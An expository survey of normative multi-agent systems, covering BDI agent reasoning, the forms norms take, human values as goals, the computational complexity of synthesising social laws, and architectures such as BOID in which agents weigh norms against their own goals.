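# Goals, values and automatic norm synthesis in normative multi-agent systems

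## Agents, goals, norms and values

A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents that share an environment and a set of explicit norms. An agent here is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions. The norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions, which the agents can generally follow or break. Researchers use norms in these systems, much as towns use traffic rules, because many parties with their own goals must act in one place and nobody can direct each of them step by step. Norms are most needed in open systems, where agents from different makers come and go and the system's designer cannot inspect their internal workings.

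Research in this area examines how agents with their own goals take norms into account. It also examines how people or programs arrive at norms that serve a stated goal, which may represent a human value such as equality or health.

### How an agent chooses what to do

Much of this work assumes belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described practical reasoning as weighing conflicting considerations in light of what someone believes, desires and cares about. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, divides this reasoning into choosing which state of affairs to bring about (deliberation) and working out how to do it (means-ends reasoning).

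Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the states it would like to bring about, and they may conflict. For example, a delivery car can have the goals of arriving by nine and saving its battery. Intentions are the desires the agent has committed to. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) add that intentions, unlike desires, must be consistent with one another.

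A BDI agent seldom works out a plan from nothing. It has a library of plan-rules, which *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) writes as φ[α]ψ: plan α is a reasonable way to achieve ψ when the agent believes φ. The agent then repeats a short cycle, which runs as follows in the outline by de Silva and colleagues:

1. The agent collects new events, such as percepts, goals from outside and subgoals left over from the previous round.
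2. It updates its beliefs from the percepts.
3. For each event it looks for plan-rules that match the event and whose conditions agree with its beliefs, and it adopts one of the plans. A plan for an outside event starts a new intention. A plan for a subgoal goes on top of an existing intention, so that each intention is a stack of plans.
4. It carries out the next step of the topmost plan in an intention. The step may be an action, or it may post a further subgoal.

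Suppose the delivery car receives the goal of being at the depot. It adopts a plan to drive to the junction, cross it and drive on. "Cross the junction" is a subgoal, and the plan library may hold two rules for it, one for an empty junction and one for a junction with another car near. If the chosen plan fails, in many BDI languages the agent tries another applicable plan, and if none is left, it returns to the parent goal and looks for a different plan to achieve that.

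This cycle does not include norms. De Silva and colleagues exclude from their survey any architecture that adds obligations as a further mental attitude, since Bratman's concept did not contain them. But a norm or a value could inform two of the agent's decisions. According to the survey, when several plan-rules fit, many languages pick one arbitrarily or by its position in the program text, and most give the agent no help in deliberating about whether to adopt a goal.

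The components of the cycle can use machine learning instead of hand-written rules, and Agiollo and Omicini surveyed systems that do this for one or more of them. In many agents that run on language models, the "beliefs" are simply text that the model processes to determine the next action. Agiollo and Omicini worry about what they call eliminativism, the tendency to drop notions such as belief, goal and intention as unnecessary once a model performs well without them. This matters in practice for normative systems because a method that compares a norm with an agent's goals must be able to find those goals.

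### Goals met or not met, and goals met by degrees

In most BDI languages a goal is either achieved or not. De Silva and colleagues distinguish several kinds of goal. A declarative achievement goal describes a state, such as being at the depot, and a rational agent drops the goal once it believes the state holds. A procedural achievement goal is a commitment to do something, and a change of belief generally does not cancel it. A maintenance goal describes a state to preserve. For example, the goal of keeping a battery charged may stay inactive until the charge falls below 20%, then immediately trigger a plan. Some languages give each goal a priority and a deadline, so that an agent that cannot achieve all its goals in time pursues the most important set it can achieve.

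Treating goals as all-or-nothing loses information, and researchers have relaxed this treatment in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to measure progress. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* uses summaries of resources and effects to estimate how complete an achievement or maintenance goal is. An agent that must give up one of two goals can then consider whether either is nearly finished.

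The second way is to let the goal itself be satisfied to a degree, regardless of progress on any plan. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for goals that stand for values, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. One example is economic equality, measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. Each goal also has a satisfaction threshold, which the agent aims to reach rather than satisfy the goal fully. If the degree of equality is taken as one minus the Gini index, a society with an index of 0.4 satisfies the goal to degree 0.6. An agent with a threshold of 0.7 will therefore act, while one with a threshold of 0.3 is already satisfied. The threshold expresses how much the value matters to the agent. The paper reports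 no experiments and doesn't specify how to obtain the goals and thresholds from people.

### Three ways to write a norm

A road junction is the standard example in this field. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, describe it as a game between two cars, each of which can go or stop. A car that stops receives 0.7 whatever the other does. A car that goes receives 1 if the other stops and 0 if the other also goes, because they collide. Each car does best by doing the opposite of the other, so two cars that arrive together need a rule for which one goes, such as "give way to a car on the left". Rules like this take three main forms in the literature.

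**A deontic operator on an action.** "Deontic" comes from the Greek for what is binding, and the operators are obligation, permission and prohibition. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, define a norm as a pair: a precondition, and an operator applied to an action. The junction rule becomes

⟨left(>), obl(stop)⟩

where left(>) is true for a car that sees, on its left, another car heading towards its right. The norm names no addressee. It applies to any agent whose own view of the scene satisfies the precondition, so an agent can tell whether the norm applies without knowing the state of the whole system. The 2017 paper writes the same rule as a prohibition on the right-hand car's going forward. With only two actions available the versions are equivalent. If the cars could also reverse, they would differ, since a prohibition on going forward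 leaves reversing open and an obligation to stop does not.

**A conditional norm with a deadline and a sanction.** The pair above gives no indication of how long the car must wait or what happens if it does not. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, use four parts instead: a condition, an obligation (O) or prohibition (F) of some state, a deadline, and a sanction. In this form the junction rule could read

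(atLine ∧ carOnLeft; F(inJunction); leftCarGone; 50 euros)

A car at the line with another car on its left must stay out of the junction until the other car has gone, or be fined 50 euros. Setting the size of the fine is a separate problem, which belongs to enforcement.

This form allows Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, to define a violation exactly over a trace, which is a finite sequence of states. A trace violates a prohibition if the condition holds in some state, the prohibited formula holds in that state or a later one, and the deadline holds in no state strictly between them. A trace violates an obligation if the condition holds in some state, the deadline holds in that state or a later one, and the required formula holds in no state from the first to the second. For example, if a car waits at the line with another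 on its left, sees the other car leave, and enters the junction in the next state, it complies with the norm. If it enters in the same state in which the other car leaves, it violates the norm, because no state lies between its waiting and its entering. Without "atLine" in the condition, the norm would also apply to a car that was already crossing when the other one came into view.

Some versions use actions rather than states. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), the condition is an action, and the deadline runs from when the agent completes it.

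**A restriction on transitions.** The third form starts from a model of the whole system: a set of states, and the transitions that the agents' joint actions can cause between them. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe a normative system as a function δ that gives, for each state, the joint actions it disallows. Applying the norms means deleting the corresponding transitions. The function may not delete everything, since the agents must always have some joint action left. With the left-hand car's action written first, the junction rule is

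δ(both cars at the junction) = {(go, go), (stop, go)}

which leaves (go, stop) and (stop, stop). Written this way, the rule visibly does not make the left-hand car move, so both cars may sit still. At a crossroads with a car on every arm, each driver has someone on the left, and if all four obey, nobody moves. Because the transition form describes the system as a whole, a program can check it for such failures by searching the transitions that remain.

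Huang and colleagues also identify a limit of the usual static rules, under which an action disallowed in a state is disallowed whenever that state recurs. In their example, two customers want the same goods from a producer that can serve only one customer at a time. Any static rule either permanently excludes one customer or allows the producer to ignore one forever. A rule that uses a record of whose turn it is solves the problem. The same problem arises at the junction if an endless stream of cars arrives from the left.

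Modelling a norm by deleting transitions assumes that nobody can break it. Huang and colleagues suggest giving each joint action a cost instead, so that agents may still choose it. *Big, but not unruly* (2014) applies the restrictions only to a chosen coalition of agents and leaves everyone else free to disobey.

All three forms govern what agents do, which distinguishes norms from the goals they serve. A traffic authority wants no collisions, but as Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues observe, not colliding is not under an agent's direct control, so "do not collide" cannot itself be a norm. The authority has to forbid or require something that drivers do control, such as speed or stopping. Norm synthesis, the automatic construction of norms for a stated objective, is difficult mostly because of this gap between the objective and what agents control.

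### Prescriptions, conventions and the life of a norm

The norms above are prescriptions. Someone states them, and agents learn of them and decide how to respond. Other researchers use "norm" for a convention, an unwritten regularity. In the 2017 paper on the junction game, a norm in this sense exists once most agents follow the same strategy and each prefers to follow it if the others do. "Give way to the left" and "give way to the right" would work equally well as conventions. If part of the population settles on one and part on the other, agents may be confused about which norm prevails, because they have no explicit text to consult.

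Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, compare how norms develop in these two traditions. A convention begins as one agent's strategy, spreads as others copy it, and has emerged when enough of them follow it. A prescription goes through more stages, starting with its creation by a designer or by synthesis. Synthesis can run off-line, before the agents start, or on-line, while they are running. Agents then identify the norm, add it to their beliefs, and decide whether to adopt it, that is, to take it as a reason for their own actions. They may also pass it on to others.

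A system can enforce norms through regimentation or sanctions. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as a barrier across the right-hand road would. Sanctions penalize violations without preventing them, which preserves the agents' autonomy but allows some disobedience.

A norm in force may also need revision. Dell'Anna and colleagues (2018) imagine a road 10 km long with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of 10,000 euros for breaking it. The system's objective is that no car should spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs at least 40. Raising the limit to 20 km/h reduces the minimum time to 30 minutes. Dell'Anna and colleagues call such a change a relaxation, because fewer courses of events now violate the norm. Cutting the fine to 5 euros would have a similar effect, since more drivers would ignore the limit.

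Finally, norms can disappear because agents forget them or the system withdraws them. In the 2013 system by Morales and colleagues, a norm becomes inactive when a more general one replaces it, but the system keeps the old norm and can restore it if the general one performs badly.

Research has covered these stages unevenly. Morris-Martin and colleagues criticise work on synthesis for concentrating on finding a suitable set of norms, then assuming either that agents will adopt them or that the system will regiment them. This is a fair criticism of much of the early work, and it matters because any claim that a synthesised norm achieves its objective holds only for agents that comply.

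### What a value is

Computer scientists who bring human values into these systems mostly borrow their account of values from social psychology, particularly the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that motivate action. They are abstract and hold across situations, whereas norms usually refer to particular actions or circumstances. People use values as standards for judging actions, policies, other people and events. Each person ranks values by importance, and since almost any action bears on several at once, the trade-off among them guides behaviour.

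Schwartz distinguishes ten broad values by the goal each expresses and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour independence and change, are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence, which concern the welfare of others. Hedonism lies between stimulation and achievement. Surveys in 82 countries support the theory, although individuals differ a good deal in their priorities.

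The link between values and goals is the useful part for software. Montes and colleagues cannot program "gender equality" directly, but they can program a goal that gives it meaning in one setting. At work the goal might be equal pay and advancement for equal work, and at home it might be an even division of chores. An agent can check such a grounding goal against the state of the system, and later work turns the goal into a formula, called a semantics function, that scores each state. Two agents that both claim to care about equality may ground it differently and so disagree about an outcome.

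Research on normative multi-agent systems borrows only part of Schwartz's account of values. In that account, values carry feeling once something activates them, and people are rarely aware of them in everyday decisions. A program that computes a score reproduces neither feature. Schwartz also notes that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times, whereas a norm fixes one trade-off for every situation that meets its condition. A poor compromise between two values is therefore repeated each time the norm applies.

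### Where goals do their work

An agent in a normative system considers its goals when it chooses its actions. Suppose a car is late for a delivery and has a plan that would get it to the depot by nine, but a norm forbids the next step of that plan and violating the norm carries a fine. The car's choice depends on how it weighs arriving on time against the norm and the fine. If some of its goals represent values, such as the safety of others, it weighs those too.

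Value-motivated goals also matter when someone chooses the norms. Montes and colleagues argue that these goals can be used to evaluate a norm, just as they are used to evaluate an action, either by what the norm prescribes or by the outcomes it leads to. They favour judging norms by outcomes, which an agent could work out by formal reasoning or observe in a simulation. In the 2017 junction game, for example, the candidate norms are giving way to the left, giving way to the right, always giving way, and no restriction. Suppose both cars hold the same norm and obey it.

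| Norm | Left-hand car | Right-hand car |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction, and both go | 0 | 0 |
| Give way to the right | 0.7 | 1 |
| Give way to the left | 1 | 0.7 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the only goal is to avoid collisions, any of the last three norms will do. A goal of short journeys rules out "always give way". A goal of equal treatment in each encounter supports "always give way", though less strongly if every car is on the left about as often as on the right. Whichever norm is chosen, the agents subject to it still have their own goals. Under "give way to the left", the right-hand car gets 0.7, whereas it would have got 1 by going first.

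## Social laws computed before the agents run, from 1992

A person can compare the junction game's four candidate norms in a table, but a building full of robots has far too many, so the designer needs a program to search them. Shoham and Tennenholtz turned this search into a precise computational problem in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and gave the fuller account in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They define a social law as a set of restrictions on actions that applies to every agent and that the designer fixes before the agents start.

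### Traffic laws for robots

The motivating case was a plan at Stanford to put about 100 mobile robots in one building, with different members of the department programming them. A single programmer could in principle plan every robot's movements, but would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, the robots could negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but in a crowded building they might have to negotiate at every step. A rule such as "keep to the right" prevents many conflicts in advance and leaves each programmer free to plan the rest.

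Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote traffic laws by hand for robots on an n × n grid to see how much freedom such rules can leave. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. Robots receive new destinations at random times. The strictest law is for robots with no sensors, and sends them all around one fixed loop that visits every cell. They cannot collide because they all move in the same direction at the same speed. But on a 4 × 4 grid the loop has 16 cells, so a robot whose destination is the cell just behind it must travel 15 steps.

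A much looser law works if robots can detect others one cell away. The floor is divided by a coarse grid of one-way streets, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. Robots enter a junction in order of arrival and follow stricter rules inside the blocks between streets. A trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes about t + 2n under this law, provided there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long, whereas on the loop it can take almost n² steps.

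Both laws depend on the shape of the grid. *Determination of Social Laws for Multiagent Mobilization* (Onn and Tennenholtz, 1997) gave an algorithm that produces a traffic law for any 2-connected network, meaning one that stays connected when any single node is removed.

### What makes a law useful

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general theory, which covers any kind of action, a constraint is a pair (a, φ) that forbids action a in every state where φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints with at most one for each action. The effect of an action depends on the law in force. T(s, a, law) is the set of states an agent might end up in if it performs a in state s while everyone follows the law. A stricter law can shrink this set but never enlarge it, because the other agents have fewer ways to interfere. If the law forbids a in s, the set is empty.

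The designer also picks focal states, the states an agent might start from or want to reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a plan that obeys the law and is certain to reach s₂, whatever the other agents do within the law. The plan may react to events instead of following a fixed sequence of actions.

For example, suppose two robots start in different cells of a 2 × 2 grid. Each can step anticlockwise, step clockwise or stay, and all four cells are focal.

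| What the law forbids | Possible results of stepping anticlockwise | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The next cell, or a collision | No |
| Clockwise steps | The next cell, or a collision with a robot that stayed there | No |
| Staying | The next cell, or a collision with a robot coming the other way | No |
| Clockwise steps and staying | The next cell | Yes |
| All steps | None, since the law forbids the step | No |

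Under the useful law, both robots circle at the same speed, and each can reach any cell within three steps. A law forbidding anticlockwise steps and staying put would work equally well. Since a system often has several useful laws, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposed minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing among them.

The objective here is the agents' own goals. The designer needs to know only the range of goals an agent might have, not which one it has at a given moment. Specifying the function T requires much more knowledge, because the designer must know how each law changes the results of each action. In the example, someone has to work out that the two bans together remove the risk of collision before the search for a law can begin.

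### Why the search is hard

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the input. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Trying every possible law soon becomes impractical, since 40 actions would give about a trillion laws even if a law could only allow or forbid each action outright.

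The proof uses 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Shoham and Tennenholtz turn the list into a chain of states with one link per clause. The agent can cross the link for "x or y or not z" by performing the action "x", "y" or "not z". But the action "x" works only if the law forbids the action "not x", and likewise for the others. Forbidding "not x" therefore amounts to making x true, and a law that lets the agent travel the whole chain gives an assignment that satisfies every clause. So a fast method for finding useful laws would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

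This NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, and a designer who computes a law only once may be able to accept a long computation. Shoham and Tennenholtz also found two sets of conditions that make the problem polynomial. The first applies to agents whose state is made up of parts, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position, when only a few laws affect how each part changes. The second requires that few transitions matter in any state, that the number of focal states is fixed, and that the plans between them are short and pass through a predictable sequence of states. The problem becomes NP-complete again if the designer drops the requirement on the number of focal states, the length of plans or their predictability.

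### When an agent disobeys

Robots on the fixed loop have no sensors and never stop, so if one breaks down, the next will run into it. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged that they had assumed every agent obeys the laws, and left open how vulnerable such a society is to rogue agents.

Tennenholtz (1998) addressed part of this problem with stable social laws, which make it irrational for an agent to deviate. In the junction game, "give way to the left" is stable, because the right-hand car would lose by driving into the other car. "Always give way" is not stable, because a car that expects the other to stop gains by going. Stable laws protect against self-interested agents but not broken ones, and to design them, the designer must know what the agents want.

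### Objectives written as formulas

Focal states can express only one kind of objective, that every agent can get where it wants to go. A designer may also want to ensure that no group can block a corridor, or that an ambulance can always reach the hospital. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express such requirements. Its characteristic formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, means that the agents in group A have strategies that make ψ true whatever everyone else does. For example, if F means "eventually", ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F depot means that the robot can ensure that it eventually reaches the depot.

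Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007) used alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to state the objective of a social law. They reduced the search for a law to model checking, in which a program tests whether a formula is true in a model of the system. Dell'Anna and colleagues report that deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete for an arbitrary ATL objective, but takes polynomial time if the objective uses only propositional logic, without strategies or time. Here the designer sets the objective, which may concern what agents are able to do. The designer needs a complete model of the states and transitions. The objective is guaranteed to hold as long as no agent takes a forbidden transition.

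In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (2024), Galimullin and Kuijer expressed a law's conditions in ATL. A law could then allow a robot to enter a corridor only if the robot has a strategy for getting out again. They proved that synthesis remains NP-complete, as it was for conditions without strategies.

Christelis and Rovatsos (2009) started from a planning domain, which describes each action by its preconditions and effects and is much more compact than a list of every state. Their algorithm produces prohibitions as extra preconditions. For example, the action "move to cell y" might acquire the precondition that y is empty. An agent cannot perform an action whose precondition is false, so this is regimentation, and the guarantee depends on the designer's control over how actions are carried out. Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for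 Multi-Agent Systems*, list the algorithm's running time as exponential.

### Norms that create an equilibrium

Agents that cannot break a norm still choose among the actions it allows. In *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, Perelli (2019) gives each agent a goal in order to predict these choices. The goals are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single course of events with operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Some systems have no equilibrium, and others have equilibria the designer does not want. Perelli's norms disable particular actions at particular times to create an equilibrium or eliminate the unwanted ones.

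In Perelli's example, two users share files through a server. Whatever one uploads, the other downloads a step later, and each wants to keep receiving data forever. If both upload constantly, both achieve their goals, so this is an equilibrium. But the designer doesn't want them to ever download at the same time, since that could overload the system. A norm that stops one user from uploading on odd steps and the other on even steps prevents simultaneous downloads in every equilibrium.

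However, an equilibrium in which neither user ever uploads is still possible under the norm. Neither user can do better by changing strategy alone, because each depends on the other's uploads. The designer's objective is met because nobody downloads anything, but both users' goals fail. Perelli's guarantee covers the designer's formula, and the agents' goals are used only to predict what they will do. The designer must know both those goals and the whole system. The guarantee also does not cover groups of agents changing their strategies together.

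If the designer can switch off any action, some norm always produces an equilibrium, because it can leave each agent only one option at each step. Such a norm is as rigid as the robots' loop. Finding a norm is harder when the designer controls only some of the actions. Perelli also looks for the set of actions that takes the fewest resources to control, or for a norm that stays within a limited supply of energy. The paper gives worst-case bounds but no running times, because it contains no implementation.

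### Norms with memory

Alechina and colleagues assume nothing about the agents' goals, which the designer of an open system seldom knows. They need to know only the actions available to the agents, the effects of those actions, the norms already in force and the designer's objective. Their dynamic norms are finite-state machines. At each step the machine reads the state of the system, outputs a list of forbidden actions for each agent, and updates its internal state. The internal state serves as the norm's memory. In the example of the producer and two customers, it records whose turn it is.

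The objective is a formula in ATL*, an extension of ATL that allows more complex statements about time. Two types of objective are especially common. A strategic permission requires that some agents be able to bring something about. For example, each ambulance must be able to park in its own place whenever it is ready, which a norm can ensure by forbidding everyone else to park there. A strategic prohibition requires that some agents be unable to bring something about. For example, a group of young offenders must not be able to hold a road race. A ban on fast driving would prevent the race but would also slow down ambulances. The designer can avoid this by adding the ambulances' permission to the objective, and the norm can then apply only to the offenders.

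A smaller example shows why a norm may need memory. One agent can only wait, while the other can wait or ask for help. A request leads to work in the next step, and if both agents wait, they rest. The objective is two consecutive steps of rest after any work. A norm that forbids requests at the next two opportunities after work begins achieves this. A total ban on requests would also achieve it, since work would never occur. If the designer wants the second agent to be able to cause more work later, the objective must include that. No static rule can then succeed, because it treats the first and second steps of rest alike. Alechina and colleagues leave the synthesis of minimally restrictive norms to future work.

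To find a norm, Alechina and colleagues add an imaginary player to the system, who chooses which actions to forbid at each step. A norm that achieves the objective corresponds to a winning strategy for this player, and model checking can find one. As in Perelli's work, the agents cannot choose a forbidden action, so the guarantee assumes regimentation. They maintain that the method could easily be adapted to produce norms backed by sanctions, but an agent willing to accept the penalty could then break the norm and prevent the objective from being achieved.

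These richer objectives make the search much harder. The time needed can grow like 2ⁿ for problems in EXPTIME and like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for problems in 2EXPTIME, and 3EXPTIME adds another exponential. For n = 5, these are 32, about 4.3 billion, and a number with more than a billion digits.

| Objective | Norms with memory? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent can move between focal states | No | NP-complete |
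| An ATL formula | No | NP-complete |
| A formula in computation tree logic (CTL), about what holds on some or all possible futures | Yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| Some equilibrium satisfies an LTL formula | Yes | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Every equilibrium satisfies an LTL formula | Yes | Solvable in 3EXPTIME |
| A strategic permission in ATL* | Yes | Solvable in 2EXPTIME |
| A strategic prohibition in ATL* | Yes | Solvable in 3EXPTIME |

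The CTL result is from Huang and colleagues. "Solvable in" gives only an upper limit, although Alechina and colleagues conjecture that their general limit cannot be improved. A strategic prohibition that covers every agent needs only 2EXPTIME. Removing existing norms to achieve a new objective is 2EXPTIME-complete. If the designer can switch off every action, both of Perelli's LTL problems become PSPACE-complete, so they need only polynomial memory.

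The rows are not strictly comparable because Shoham and Tennenholtz measure the input by the number of states, whereas Perelli describes states with true-or-false variables, and 20 of these can describe about a million states. The problems can also be hard when norms have no memory. Bulling and Dastani (2016) asked whether a memoryless norm could make some equilibrium, or every equilibrium, satisfy an LTL formula when the agents' preferences are known. Alechina and colleagues report that these problems are complete for classes one and two levels above NP.

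A designer can still use these methods on small systems. Part of the running time depends on the length of the formula, which is often short. But every algorithm for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem takes doubly exponential time on some inputs, so faster computers will not make the general methods practical for large systems.

### Norms from recorded behaviour

All the methods above need a model of the system. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision*, instead use a set of recorded traces, each labelled good or bad according to whether the system's objective was achieved. They then look for a conditional norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace violates. Whoever labels the traces decides the objective, but does not have to express it as a formula and only needs to recognise a bad outcome, such as a crash.

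In their example, heavy trucks sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street. The good traces show a truck descending slowly, another vehicle descending at more than 15 mph, and a truck driving fast elsewhere. In both bad traces, a truck exceeds 15 mph on the slope. Dell'Anna and colleagues give several norms that fit these records, including the following two:

(truck on slope; F(truck on slope ∧ over 15 mph); off slope)

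(truck on slope; F(over 15 mph); off slope)

The two norms look equivalent but differ when a truck descends slowly and is already going faster than 15 mph in the first recorded state after the slope. The truck violates only the second norm, because a deadline reached in the same state as the forbidden speed comes too late to prevent the violation. None of the five traces contains this case, so we cannot tell from the data which norm is better.

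Finding a norm that fits the labels is NP-complete, for both obligations and prohibitions. The same is true of finding a set of norms, which never needs to contain more norms than there are bad traces, and of finding a norm within a given distance of an existing one. The latter is useful when people already accept the old norm and want to change it as little as possible. The proofs again use 3-SAT.

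Some sets of traces cannot be separated by any conditional norm. Suppose a good trace passes through states s₁, s₂ and s₃, and a bad one differs only in staying in s₁ for one extra step. A conditional norm cannot count the steps, but one of Alechina's finite-state machines could. Separation also depends on which properties the traces record. If trucks crash only on wet roads and the traces omit the weather, a norm may forbid too much or fail to separate the traces.

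A norm that fits every trace may still fail to prevent future crashes. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their norms correct, because they assume no knowledge of what causes the bad outcomes. Corapi and colleagues (2011) obtained such proofs with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. But their method needs use cases whose desired outcomes are written in the same language as the norms, which rules out an objective such as "no crashes".

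The traces show how agents behaved before the new norm existed. If the norm slows trucks on the steep street, some drivers may switch to another street, and the traces may contain no records of trucks there. A designer can discover this change only after the norm takes effect, which is one reason to generate norms while the system is running.

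## Agents that weigh norms against their own goals, from 1998

Most methods for computing social laws give the agent no choice about following a norm, because the designer either assumes obedience or removes the forbidden action. In the late 1990s researchers began to design agents that could know about a norm and still break it, which Castelfranchi and colleagues called deliberative normative agents. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes them as able to recognise a norm, adopt it, or deliberately violate it in particular contexts. The designer has to specify how the agent decides, and the proposals differ mainly in how they compare a norm with a goal.

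### A fixed order of priority

The simplest way for an agent to weigh norms against its own goals is to rank them. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) added obligations to the beliefs, desires and intentions of the BDI agent. They had in mind an agent overloaded with input, whose main problem is choosing which desires and obligations to follow rather than working out how to reach its goals. They list fifteen kinds of conflict, from one between two beliefs to one involving all four components.

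Each component holds default rules of the form a ↪ w, meaning "if a, then normally w". A rule is applicable if the agent has already accepted a and has not accepted the opposite of w. The agent then reasons as follows:

1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It applies its belief rules until they yield nothing new.
3. It goes to the next component in its order of priority, applies one applicable rule, and returns to the belief rules to work out what follows.
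4. If a component has no applicable rule, the agent moves on to the next one. When no component has any left, it stops and passes the accepted statements, called an extension, to a planner.

The order settles conflicts because the first rule to apply blocks any later rule that contradicts it. Suppose the delivery car is late and sees another car on its left. It has an obligation rule, "car on left ↪ wait", and a desire rule, "late ↪ go". If obligations come first, the car accepts "wait", infers from its belief rules that it will arrive after nine, and can no longer apply the desire rule. If desires come first, it accepts "go" and can no longer apply the obligation rule.

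Four components allow 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first, since an agent whose desires overrode its beliefs would be guilty of wishful thinking. They call an agent social if its obligations come before its desires and selfish if the reverse is true. An agent is "simple-minded", or stable, if its earlier intentions come before both. The late car behaves as follows under each order:

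| Order | Type | No earlier intention | Had already intended to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, O, I, D | Social | Waits | Waits |
| B, O, D, I | Social | Waits | Waits |
| B, I, O, D | Social, simple-minded | Waits | Crosses |
| B, I, D, O | Simple-minded | Crosses | Crosses |
| B, D, I, O | Selfish | Crosses | Crosses |
| B, D, O, I | Selfish | Crosses | Crosses |

The third row shows that even a social agent can violate an obligation if it decided earlier to do something else and does not reconsider. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes socially responsible BOID agents as regimenting norms, since they always choose actions that fulfil their obligations. This fits the first two rows but not the third.

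An agent that settles each conflict as it arises can choose badly, as Broersen and colleagues show with an example from Dignum and colleagues. Al has promised one task to Bob and an incompatible one to Chris. He is also obliged to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. This obligation doesn't exist until Al decides against Bob, but he should consider it when deciding, because failing to tell Bob might damage his reputation more than leaving the task undone. The full BOID agent therefore works out several complete extensions, including the consequences of each choice, before selecting one. The later paper *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) concentrates on how an agent adopts future goals and sets priorities among them.

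Ranking components gives an agent a character, such as social or selfish, but it also prevents the agent from considering how much is at stake in a particular case. Every rule in one component takes priority over every rule in another, so a social agent gives up its most important desire to meet its most trivial obligation, while a selfish agent ignores a grave obligation to satisfy a passing wish.

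### Which goals a norm helps and which it hinders

In *Social Power and Norms*, Lopez y Lopez (2003) describes agents that decide whether to adopt and obey norms by deliberating about their own goals, never as an end in itself. Each agent has motivations that determine how important its goals are. It also uses these motivations to decide whether to belong to a society, since membership brings both help from others and duties towards them.

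In this account, an agent decides separately whether to adopt a norm and whether to comply with it. It may accept that a norm applies to it and that the issuing authority is legitimate, but find that complying in a particular case would prevent something it wants. It can then compare the goals that compliance would hinder with those that punishment would hinder, which Lopez y Lopez calls the pressured strategy. An opportunistic agent compares the goals that compliance would hinder with those that a reward would help it achieve.

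For example, giving way may make the delivery car miss its nine o'clock delivery. If the punishment for not giving way is a day's exclusion from the depot, the car would miss all of the next day's deliveries. A pressured car gives way if those matter more to it than the nine o'clock delivery. If the punishment is a 50-euro fine and none of the car's goals depends on money, the car drives on. A sanction affects such an agent only through its goals, so an authority that does not know those goals cannot tell whether the sanction will work.

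Lopez y Lopez also describes simpler strategies, in which agents don't weigh norms against their goals. Social agents accept every norm, rebellious agents reject every norm, fearful agents respond to any punishment, and greedy agents respond to any reward. Other agents imitate their neighbours or return favours, and a population can mix all of these strategies.

### Norms that filter or rank plans

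A BDI agent usually has several plans for a goal, and a norm can affect which one it picks. The Normative Agent architecture (NoA) of Kollingbaum and Norman originally removed any action that violated an adopted norm. Its agents have no goals or values of their own that could compete with norms, so they always comply. A later version labels forbidden actions instead of removing them. According to Alcaraz, these agents still violate a norm only when they cannot comply, for instance because two norms conflict.

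Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues argue in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* that earlier architectures limited the agent's autonomy more than the norms required. Removing a whole plan because of one norm can be wasteful, so their ν-BDI agent (the Greek letter nu stands for "norm" and sounds like "new") rules out only particular ways of carrying out a plan.

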